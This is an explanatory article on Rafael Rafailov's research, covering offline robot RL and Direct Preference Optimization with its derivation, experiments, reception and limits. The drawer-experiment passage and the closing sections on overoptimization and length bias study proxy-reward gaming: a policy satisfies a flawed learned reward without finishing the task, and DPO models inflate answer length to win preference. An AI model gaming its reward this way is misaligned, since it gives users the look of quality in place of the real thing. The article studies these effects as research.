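# Rafael Rafailov: his career and research, from robot learning to preference optimization and beyond

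## Education, finance and learning robot control from recorded data

Rafael Rafailov is a reinforcement learning researcher best known as the first-listed author of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 Stanford paper that changed how developers train language models on human preferences. He moved to language models from robotics, where he had worked since 2020 on training robots from recordings of past behaviour instead of new trial and error.

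Most of the following account comes from Rafailov's own homepage. He graduated from UC Berkeley with highest honors in applied mathematics, statistics and economics, then worked as a junior portfolio manager in Goldman Sachs' Quantitative Investment Strategies unit before graduate school. At Stanford he took master's degrees in statistics and computer science, then began a PhD in computer science under Chelsea Finn. Finn works on robot learning and on meta-learning, which means training a system to get better at learning new tasks. He was a course assistant for her meta-learning course, CS330, in autumn 2020 and head course assistant a year later.

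The end of his PhD is harder to date. His homepage still describes him as a PhD student, but its latest news item is from January 2022. Finn's CV, which has entries up to 2025, lists him under both master's and PhD research. It gives a later job for many of her other PhD students but not for him. Neither document gives his thesis title or a degree date.

### Learning without new trials

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and reward rather than by copying correct answers. At each step the system, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total future reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

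Trials on a physical robot are slow and sometimes dangerous. Offline RL avoids them during training by using a fixed set of recorded data to train the policy. The drawback is distribution shift, the gap between the situations in the training data and those the trained system meets or creates.

A robot arm might have to learn from recordings that show only slow movements. A typical algorithm estimates the value of each action (the total reward that should follow from it) and then moves the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates. The recordings keep the estimates for slow movements accurate, but those for fast movements are extrapolated. Some are far too high, and the algorithm will favour those actions when it searches for the maximum. In ordinary RL, the arm would try the fast movement and knock something over, and the estimate would drop, but offline RL collects no new data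 to correct the error.

Rafailov's first research addressed this problem by arguing that recorded data can train capable agents if training penalizes whatever the data do not cover. This approach is called pessimism, or conservatism. Two 2020 algorithms, MOPO and MOReL, had already applied it to tasks where the agent receives a compact numerical description of its state. Rafailov and his co-authors extended it to camera images.

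### LOMPO: subtracting the uncertainty

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (2020), by Rafailov, Tianhe Yu and two colleagues, introduced a method called LOMPO. Rafailov and Yu are joint first authors. LOMPO builds a simulator, usually called a world model, from the recordings and trains the policy inside it.

An encoder network first compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and a decoder learns to rebuild the image from that list. Several transition models then learn to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. At each time step training updates just one of them, picked at random, so the whole group costs about as much to train as a single model and all its members share one latent space. Where recordings are plentiful the members should agree, and where recordings are thin their predictions scatter.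 LOMPO takes that scatter (strictly, the variance of the log-likelihoods across the group) as its measure of uncertainty, $u$, and trains the policy on a reduced reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the latent state, $a$ the action, $r$ the predicted reward averaged over the group, and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. If the weight is 2, an action with a predicted reward of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.3 has a penalised reward of 1.0 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. An action with a predicted reward of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.05 has a penalised reward of 0.6, so training favours it.

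The formula inherits a guarantee from MOPO. If $u$ is an upper bound on the world model's error, no policy gets more reward under the penalty than it would in reality. The resulting policy also falls short of the best one by at most $2\lambda$ times the uncertainty that the best policy would accumulate. Pessimism therefore sacrifices little reward when the recordings cover good behaviour, but more when they don't. However, nobody has such a bound for a neural network, and Rafailov and colleagues acknowledged that their disagreement score was a heuristic stand-in for it.

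They tested LOMPO on four simulated tasks with image input: a walking figure, a robotic claw turning a screw, a hand manipulating a pen, and an arm opening a door. Scores run from about 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. LOMPO scored highest in nine of the eleven combinations of task and dataset. The most informative baseline is a similar world model without the penalty. On the pen task, with recordings from a partly trained agent, LOMPO scored 82.8 and the unpenalized version scored 5.2. On the claw task with the same kind of data, the scores were 71.8 and 72.4, so the penalty did not help there.

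LOMPO scored 0.0 when the door recordings came only from an expert, while behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, scored 97.4. Rafailov and colleagues attributed this to a known weakness of world models that learn from narrow expert data. An expert's recordings contain few mistakes, so a simulator fitted to them has little basis for predicting what happens after one.

The experiment with a real robot is more persuasive. A Franka Panda arm had to find the handle of an open desk drawer, hook it and push the drawer shut, using images from one overhead camera. The training data were 1,000 recorded trajectories that other researchers had collected for a different paper. The reward came from a classifier trained on 200 hand-labelled images to judge whether the drawer was closed. In 24 of 25 trials the arm reached the handle and pushed the drawer, and in 19 (76%) it closed the drawer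 fully. Three baselines, including the world model without a penalty, had a 0% success rate. The evidence is limited to one task and 25 trials, and the team did not test behaviour cloning or conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading offline method that uses no world model, on the robot. Their explanation for the incomplete closings is interesting given Rafailov's later work. They suspected that the classifier labelled the drawer "closed" when it was still slightly open, in which case the policy would have satisfied the learned reward without fully completing the task.

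### COMBO: lowering the value estimates

Two months later came a paper that disputed the need for uncertainty estimates at all. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, with Rafailov third of six authors, argued that such estimates are unreliable when the world model is a deep network. On two simulated tasks they compared the uncertainty measure from MOPO with the world model's true error and found that the first predicted the second poorly. (LOMPO's own disagreement score is a different measure, and they did not test it.)

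COMBO also starts by fitting a world model to the recordings and running the current policy inside it. The pessimism enters afterwards, when the algorithm fits its value estimates $Q$ by minimizing

$$\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[Q]-\mathbb{E}_{D}[Q]\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{d_f}\big[(Q-\hat{\mathcal B}Q)^2\big]$$

The second term is ordinary RL. It moves each value towards $\hat{\mathcal B}Q$, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, over a mixture $d_f$ of recorded and simulated experience. The first term is new. It lowers the values of state-action pairs that the policy visits in simulation ($\rho$) and raises the values of pairs in the recordings ($D$), with $\beta$ setting the strength. The two effects cancel for a pair that is equally common in both.

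In the simplest case, where values are stored in a table, the net correction to a pair's value is $-\beta(\rho-d)/d_f$, where $\rho$ is the pair's frequency in simulated experience, $d$ is its frequency in the recordings, and $d_f$ is its frequency in the mixture of the two. The correction doesn't require an estimate of the world model's error. If a pair makes up 10% of simulated experience and 2% of the recordings, and the mixture is half and half, $d_f$ is 6%. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the correction is −0.3 × 0.08/0.06 = −0.4, and a value of 2.0 drops to 1.6. If the two frequencies are swapped, the value rises to 2.4.

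Yu and colleagues proved that, for a large enough $\beta$, COMBO's average value estimate at the starting states does not exceed the true one. They chose COMBO's settings using only the recorded data, whereas earlier work had often chosen an offline algorithm's settings by running trials.

In their most demanding tests, the goal differed from that of the recorded behaviour. A simulated half-cheetah had to jump using recordings of running, an ant had to move at a 30-degree angle using recordings of running, and a robot arm had to close a door using recordings of opening it.

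| Task | Average in the data | COMBO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, jump | −1022.6 | 5308.7 | 4016.6 | 3228.7 | 741.1 |
| Ant, 30-degree angle | 866.7 | 2776.9 | 2530.9 | 2660.3 | 2473.4 |
| Arm, close the door | 5% | 98.3% | 65.8% | 42.9% | 36.7% |

The best half-cheetah episode in the data scored 1808.6, so COMBO's policy did much better than any recorded episode. Its results with image input were more mixed. COMBO reached 96.7% on the expert-only door data, where LOMPO had failed, but plain copying had scored about the same in the earlier paper. On the walking task, COMBO and LOMPO performed similarly, and each was ahead on two of the four datasets.

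Yu and colleagues counted COMBO as best in 9 of 12 settings on D4RL, a standard set of offline benchmarks. In one of the nine, behaviour cloning scored slightly higher, 111.9 to 111.1, so a strict count gives eight. Yu and colleagues also claimed that COMBO has the advantage of working without an uncertainty estimate, which may be inaccurate and hard to obtain, and *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies the same advantage.

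In *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2020) trained simulated agents on recordings of several tasks so that they could adapt to a new one from fewer than five recorded attempts. Rafailov is second of five authors. In *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models*, Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2021) used an expert's video demonstrations instead of a reward. Their method, V-MAIL, trains a policy inside a world model until a second network can no longer distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. It needs new interaction with the environment to build the world model.

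A method with no world model soon outscored V-MAIL on three tasks. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (2023) describes the method, which reached 75% of expert performance in between an eighth and a third of the time V-MAIL took.

### Robotics alongside language work

Rafailov kept publishing robotics papers after he turned to language models. *MOTO* (Rafailov, Hatch and colleagues, 2024) studied robots that train on recordings first and then continue with live practice. It appeared at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2023, with Rafailov and Kyle Hatch as equal first authors. The paper contains the most awkward evidence against his early methods, LOMPO and COMBO, which had very low success rates on most of ten simulated manipulation tasks with only nine or ten demonstrations each.

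The team thinks this probably happens because both methods store latent states for reuse. When new experience changes the encoder, the stored states no longer have the meaning they had when they were saved. The two methods were built for purely offline learning, which this test did not measure, but it is not unusual for a robot to keep practising.

MOTO generates fresh simulated experience at each training step instead of storing it. In a simulated kitchen where the robot had to operate four objects, it succeeded in 100% of attempts on one dataset and 90.5% on another, while DreamerV2, the strongest competing method, succeeded in 77.5% and 13.5%. MOTO also returned to penalizing disagreement among transition models, which COMBO had not done. Rafailov and colleagues warned that too much of this pessimism can stop a policy from exploring or generalizing, which hurts most when the recordings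 are poor or incomplete.

The kitchen tasks are part of *D5RL* (2024), a benchmark for offline RL. Rafailov is the first of twelve authors on the paper, which appeared at the Reinforcement Learning Conference that year, according to Finn's CV.

He is seventh author of *OpenVLA* (2024), a robot model with 7 billion parameters that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. The team started from a language model joined to an image encoder. They divided each dimension of movement into 256 intervals, gave each interval a token in the model's vocabulary, and trained the model on 970,000 recorded demonstrations to predict the next token. Its success rate across 29 tasks was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, a closed model with 55 billion parameters.

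Other researchers have widely adopted OpenVLA. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes that numerous later systems use it as their backbone, and *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) calls it the first fully open-source model of its kind at that size. OpenVLA learns by imitating a very large and varied set of recordings, with no reward, value estimate or penalty for uncertainty. This supports the part of Rafailov's early position that concerns recorded data, but suggests that the pessimism may be unnecessary with enough good demonstrations.

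### How developers trained language models on preferences in early 2023

RL requires a reward, and for many tasks no one can write it down. The drawer experiment used a classifier instead, and V-MAIL used demonstrations. Language is harder still, since no formula defines a helpful answer. The standard solution in early 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three stages.

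The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers. A frozen copy of the result then serves as the reference model.

In the second stage the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The usual assumption is that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

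$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The third stage is RL proper, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model is now the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely, in small steps. A penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, holds the process back. For a single answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the quantity to maximize is

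$$r(x,y)-\beta\log(p/p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p$ is the answer's probability under the model in training ($\pi$), $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the reference model ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$), and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If an answer scores 2.0 and has become 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 it counts for about 1.7.

This closely resembles LOMPO. Both subtract a penalty from a learned reward to keep the policy where that reward is reliable, although the KL term measures distance from a reference model and doesn't measure uncertainty directly. Without the KL term, the policy can drift towards odd text that the reward model overrates, much as an offline robot policy drifts towards movements that aren't in its recorded data.

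The third stage was also the most demanding. A typical setup held four networks in memory (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value estimator), had to generate new text throughout training, and was sensitive to its settings. With DPO, Rafailov and his co-authors tried to get the same result without a separate reward model or an RL loop.

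## Direct Preference Optimization: the 2023 paper, its derivation and its award

Rafailov's second position was that ordinary supervised training on preference pairs can replace the last two stages of RLHF. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived a single loss for this training from the RLHF objective. Most of the case for DPO is a four-step algebraic derivation.

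### From the RLHF objective to one loss

The derivation begins with the KL-penalized reward of the RL stage, averaged over prompts and the policy's own answers:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

PPO approaches this maximum step by step, but the problem also has an exact solution. If the policy can take any form at all, the best one is

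$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For each prompt, the objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so no policy can do better than $\pi^*$.

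Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, equally probable under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0. The best policy gives the better answer a probability of 73% when $\beta$ is 1. This rises to 88% when $\beta$ is 0.5, because a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference.

For a real language model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ answers that are only 20 tokens long. DPO avoids the sum by turning the formula round. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

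$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ell^*(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $\ell^*=\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the answer's log-ratio, which measures how much more probable the answer is under the best policy than under the reference model. The troublesome term remains, but it depends only on the prompt.

The last step uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. It is the formula that developers already used to fit reward models, in which only the difference between two scores matters. Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so both scores contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a probability that involves only the policy and the reference model. DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and minimizes the negative logarithm of that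 probability, averaged over the recorded pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ell_w-\ell_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_w$ is the log-ratio of the preferred answer and $\ell_l$ that of the rejected one, both computed with $\pi_\theta$ as the policy, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

In an example with $\beta$ = 0.1, the preferred answer has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model. The rejected answer has a log-ratio of −1, so its probability is about 0.37 of what it was. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, which gives a preference probability of 0.574 and a loss of 0.554. When training starts, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693.

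A preference probability of 0.9 would require the two log-ratios to differ by about 22. The odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one would then be about 3.5 billion times as high as under the reference model. The change per token is much smaller, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the factor is about 1.25 per token.

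### What training does

For each pair of answers, the developer runs both through the model and the frozen reference copy, adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, and computes the loss. Training uses two networks instead of the four in a typical PPO setup, and the model doesn't generate any text during training.

Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so, with a weight that depends on how badly the model currently ranks the two. In the worked pair, the weight has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.426, but it would be 0.574 if the log-ratios were swapped. Rafailov and his co-authors found that the weighting matters. They also tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises one probability and lowers the other without this weight. On summarization, it produced text that repeated "when" over and over.

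DPO still learns a reward, equal to $\beta$ times the log-ratio, hence the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing rewards this way loses no generality, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. Each set of reward functions that differ only in this way contains exactly one with the log-ratio form.

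Rafailov and his coauthors used the same result to explain why PPO can be unstable. The part of the reward that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect the best policy, but it can add a lot of noise to PPO's updates. Developers usually train a value network to cancel it, but that network can be hard to train. The log-ratio form of the reward doesn't need this correction.

The proof concerns the exact optimum and assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices, which rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). It does not guarantee that a real network trained on a finite set of pairs will reach the same result as PPO; only experiments can show whether it does.

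### The experiments

The cleanest test used film reviews. GPT-2-large's task was to continue the first few words of an IMDb review in a positive tone, and an existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The team sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six possible pairs. They then made 22 training runs with different methods and settings, and compared the reward each method achieved at a given KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier, so errors in a learned reward model can't fully explain PPO's lower reward. PPO, at least as the team had implemented and tuned it, was worse at optimizing the objective.

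The second task was to summarize Reddit posts, using human preferences from earlier work at OpenAI. The model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person, and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature, which sets how random the output is. DPO's best win rate was also higher than that of best-of-N, a computationally heavy method that samples N answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. At high temperatures PPO's win rate could fall to the base model's, while DPO's was much more stable.

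The team checked GPT-4's judgments against those of 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects. One volunteer responded too late to be included in the analysis. The table shows how often each judge preferred a method's summaries to those of PPO at temperature 0.

| Judge | DPO, temperature 0.25 | Supervised fine-tuning only, temperature 0.25 | PPO, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
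| Human volunteers | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| GPT-4, asked to value conciseness | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4, simpler prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |

With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO. The team used the other prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to those from human judges, and they noted that with the simpler prompt GPT-4 favours longer, more repetitive summaries than people do. This choice is reasonable, but it means the comparison with PPO depends largely on the volunteers' judgments. They gave 272 judgments on DPO, so chance could move the 58% by about six points either way. The PPO baseline was also not very strong, since 43% of the time the volunteers preferred the model with no preference training.

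Without further training, the team then had both models summarize news articles, a kind of text neither had seen in preference training. DPO kept its lead, with GPT-4 preferring its summaries to the reference ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

The dialogue results are weaker as a comparison with PPO because the team trained no PPO model for this task. They tried a publicly available one, could not get it to outperform the base model, and used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in. For DPO, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 conversations. GPT-4 then compared the model's replies with the ones people had preferred in the dataset. DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on those replies, and it did about as well as best-of-128.

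GPT-4 was not always a good judge of the replies. When asked "what is 7 plus 2", the DPO model answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 instead chose the dataset's preferred reply, "11", as the accurate answer.

None of the models had more than 6 billion parameters. Rafailov and his co-authors left applying DPO to much larger models for future work, along with the question of whether DPO suffers from reward overoptimization. Rafailov later studied that question.

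### Who did what

Rafailov, Archit Sharma and Eric Mitchell contributed equally to the paper. Rafailov is listed first because, according to a footnote, the more junior authors come earlier. The senior authors were Stefano Ermon, who works on generative models, Christopher Manning, who works on natural language processing, and Finn. They supervised the research, suggested ideas and experiments, and helped with the writing.

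According to the paper's statement of contributions, Rafailov derived the DPO objective, proved its theoretical properties and wrote those parts of the paper. He also helped organize the experiments and contributed some of the PPO and reward-learning baselines. Sharma started the discussion of alternatives to PPO, organized much of the project, and led training and evaluation for the sentiment and summarization tasks. Mitchell wrote the first implementation, ran the first experiments, trained the larger models, and carried out the study with volunteers.

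### How much came from offline RL

The formula for the best policy was already known. Rafailov and colleagues called it straightforward to show and cited four earlier works. Two were about RL for control: a 2007 paper by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal on controlling robot arms, and a 2019 paper by Xue Bin Peng and colleagues on learning from previously collected data. The other two, from 2022 and 2023, applied related ideas to language models.

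The two control papers use weighted regression, which needs a reward for every action. The policy imitates recorded actions, with exponentially more weight on actions with higher rewards, much like the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the formula. DPO uses the formula in reverse to get a reward from a policy, and the pairwise comparison then removes the term that nobody can compute. Rafailov and his co-authors described this change of variables as their key insight.

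The contributions statement supports a link to the older work. According to it, Sharma proposed weighted regression as an alternative to PPO, and Rafailov, in discussions with Mitchell, proposed "autoregressive reward models", which build up a score token by token, as a language model builds up a probability. Mitchell and Rafailov had also used a form of weighted regression three years earlier, in their paper on offline meta-reinforcement learning. This experience probably made the formula easy for them to recognize, though neither says so in the DPO paper.

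Other researchers have noticed DPO's similarity to offline RL. *Thoughts on DPO and Offline RL*, a 2024 blog post, describes the derivation as "very familiar" to people with experience of RL. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-Based RL* (2025) groups DPO with other offline algorithms for learning from preferences. This seems slightly at odds with the original paper, which calls DPO "RL-free", although it also says that learning from human preferences typically uses a fixed, offline batch of pairs. Both descriptions are fair, because DPO has no RL loop but solves an RL problem from recorded data, as LOMPO and COMBO did.

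Rafailov later moved closer to interpreting DPO as reinforcement learning. The original derivation treats a whole answer as one action, whereas standard RLHF treats each token as an action. In *From r to Q∗* (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues addressed this mismatch and argued that a language model is also a Q-function, the same kind of value estimate that COMBO lowers for unfamiliar actions.

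Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC-HF), a method of the same type, came before DPO but did not catch on. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts it as the first modern direct alignment algorithm.

### The NeurIPS award

The paper won a runner-up award at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine learning conferences. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023) list it under "Outstanding Main Track Runner-Ups" with a paper on training language models when data are scarce. The two main track winners were a paper on auditing the privacy of machine learning systems and one that questioned whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. The NeurIPS press release (2023) also lists the runner-ups separately from the Outstanding Main Track Paper Awards. Such awards were rare at a conference that accepted 3,540 of 13,330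 submissions that year.

Some accounts omit that DPO was a runner-up. Scale Venture Partners, an investment firm that hosted a talk by Sharma and Rafailov, called it a "2023 NeurIPS Outstanding Paper". The award announcement probably contributed to the confusion, because its opening refers to "two Outstanding Paper Awards" in each of three categories, one of which is the runner-ups.

Finn sat on the six-person awards committee for the main track. Globerson and colleagues said that the process took conflicts of interest into account, but did not explain how.

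### Adoption

DPO spread slowly at first. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, dates its release to May 29, 2023. In *Lecture 6*, he attributes the delay to people not having found, until about the autumn, the data and settings that made DPO work. One setting was the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. In *Life after DPO* (2024), Lambert says the standard value became about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which people thought strangely low. The default in the original paper was twice that, so Rafailov and his co-authors had already been close.

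Zephyr β, released in October 2023, changed opinions of DPO. Hugging Face started from Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it with DPO on a dataset called UltraFeedback. The preferences in UltraFeedback come from an AI model that rated other models' answers, so DPO's first prominent success did not depend on new human judgments. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades conversations.

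Tülu 2, from Lambert's institute, followed later that autumn and scored 7.89. It had 70 billion parameters, nearly twelve times as many as the largest model in the DPO paper, and showed that the method worked at that scale. The comparison with RL remained unsettled, since Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RL, scored 8.09 on the same test.

A few weeks after the conference, Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in a letter to readers, *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, that he had felt like giving the authors a standing ovation. He noted that Mistral had already used DPO in its Mixtral model, and took the paper as evidence that university groups could still do leading work on language models with modest computing resources. He was "cautiously optimistic" about its long-term effect. Scale Venture Partners reported that Sharma and Rafailov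 advised developers to "just try DPO first".

Meta then used DPO for Llama 3 Instruct, and Nvidia used it for Nemotron 4, a model with 340 billion parameters. Lambert thinks DPO's greatest effect was to make experiments on this stage of training cheaper and easier to start. That would be enough to explain its popularity even if PPO gave slightly better models, so its popularity is weak evidence of which method is better.

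In November 2023, Bram Wallace and colleagues, including Rafailov and Ermon, adapted DPO to image generators in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps, which makes the exact probability of the finished image impractical to compute. DPO's loss needs that probability, so the team replaced it with an approximation based on how well the model removes noise at each step. They used this method to fine-tune Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open image model, on pairs of images that people had compared.

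## The limits of DPO: his own findings and those of critics

DPO does not use a separate reward model, but it still has the problems that reward models cause. Rafailov and his co-authors reported this themselves in four papers that appeared between March and June 2024.

The 2023 paper left open whether DPO suffers from reward overoptimization, in which further training against a proxy for human preference lowers true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI had already measured this effect in ordinary RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels, and optimized against that proxy. They found that too much optimization could lower the gold-standard score. DPO has no separate proxy, so it was unclear whether anything similar could happen.

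### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it does. (Five of the eight authors contributed equally and rolled dice for the order of their names.) They tested DPO and two related methods, identity preference optimization (IPO) and SLiC. All three use the margin from DPO's loss, $m=\beta(\ell_w-\ell_l)$, and differ in what they do with it:

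| Method | Loss for one pair | Effect of a margin above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | Loss keeps falling |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | Loss stays at zero |
| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | Loss rises again |

The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method. Each value amounts to a different KL budget, or allowed distance from the reference model. The team estimated true quality by having GPT-4 compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

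For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. With the wider KL budgets, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model diverged furthest and deteriorated almost immediately. IPO overoptimized least, and at the largest size it showed little or no overoptimization. DPO and SLiC also showed the same pattern with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's dialogue data.

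The team then fitted the results to a curve that Gao and colleagues had used for RLHF:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the win rate, which replaces the gold score, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants $\alpha$ and $b$ come from the fit. (The paper writes $b$ as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the loss.) The first term raises quality as the model moves away from its reference, and the second eventually lowers it. Quality peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/b-1}$. With made-up values of 0.2 for $\alpha$ and 0.08 for $b$, $R$ peaks at 0.36 when $d$ is about 4.5 (a KL divergence of about 20) and falls to 0.22 at twice that $d$.

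This curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The data are therefore better evidence for a rise and fall than for this particular formula. With 256 comparisons, chance alone can move a win rate near 50% by about six points either way, but the same rise and fall appeared in many runs. The experiments did not include PPO, so they don't show whether DPO overoptimizes more or less than RLHF.

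A developer would also struggle to notice the decline during training because, among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate.

### What preference pairs leave undetermined

Researchers usually attribute overoptimization in RLHF to the reward model repeatedly having to score unfamiliar text during PPO. DPO doesn't involve this step, and Rafailov and colleagues instead attributed its overoptimization to the small number of constraints in the data. Preference pairs cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, and the loss depends only on differences between the answers in each pair. Many policies can therefore reach the same minimum, including some that put most of their probability on answers nobody has judged.

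Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, any policy that also gives them equal probability minimizes the DPO loss. The policy could give A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, or of 1%, 1% and 98%, even though the data include no comparisons with C.

The team checked this by training a small network to choose paths through a tree, first on three demonstrations and then on a single preference between two paths. All three methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, and results varied between repeated DPO runs. The team acknowledged that one preference is an extreme case, but real preference datasets are also tiny compared with the number of possible answers.

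### Longer answers that pass for better ones

Excess length is the easiest of these errors to see. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on dialogue and summarization data. The answers people preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as either.

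The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the datasets, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the models' own answers. The bias was therefore hard to detect in the training data.

Park and colleagues' remedy was to subtract $\alpha$ times the answer's length from the reward before deriving the loss. The usual derivation then gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_w-\ell_l)+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

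where $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer now have less influence. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a preferred answer that is 50 tokens longer starts with a training weight of 0.38 instead of 0.5, while one that is 50 tokens shorter starts with 0.62.

At the same $\beta$, the penalty shortened answers without a statistically significant change in win rates as judged by GPT-4, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Raising $\beta$ can also shorten answers, but it limits everything else the model might learn. Models trained with the penalty had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries than models with a raised $\beta$ and the same average answer length.

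With the penalty, the dialogue model's win rate also kept improving for two epochs, whereas without it the win rate peaked within the first tenth of an epoch, when the model's answers were already almost twice as long as before DPO. Park and colleagues suspected that the model trained with standard DPO had learned to write at length and then failed to pick up subtler signs of quality. They thought many open models probably had the same problem, since nine of the top ten on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard at the time had been trained with DPO.

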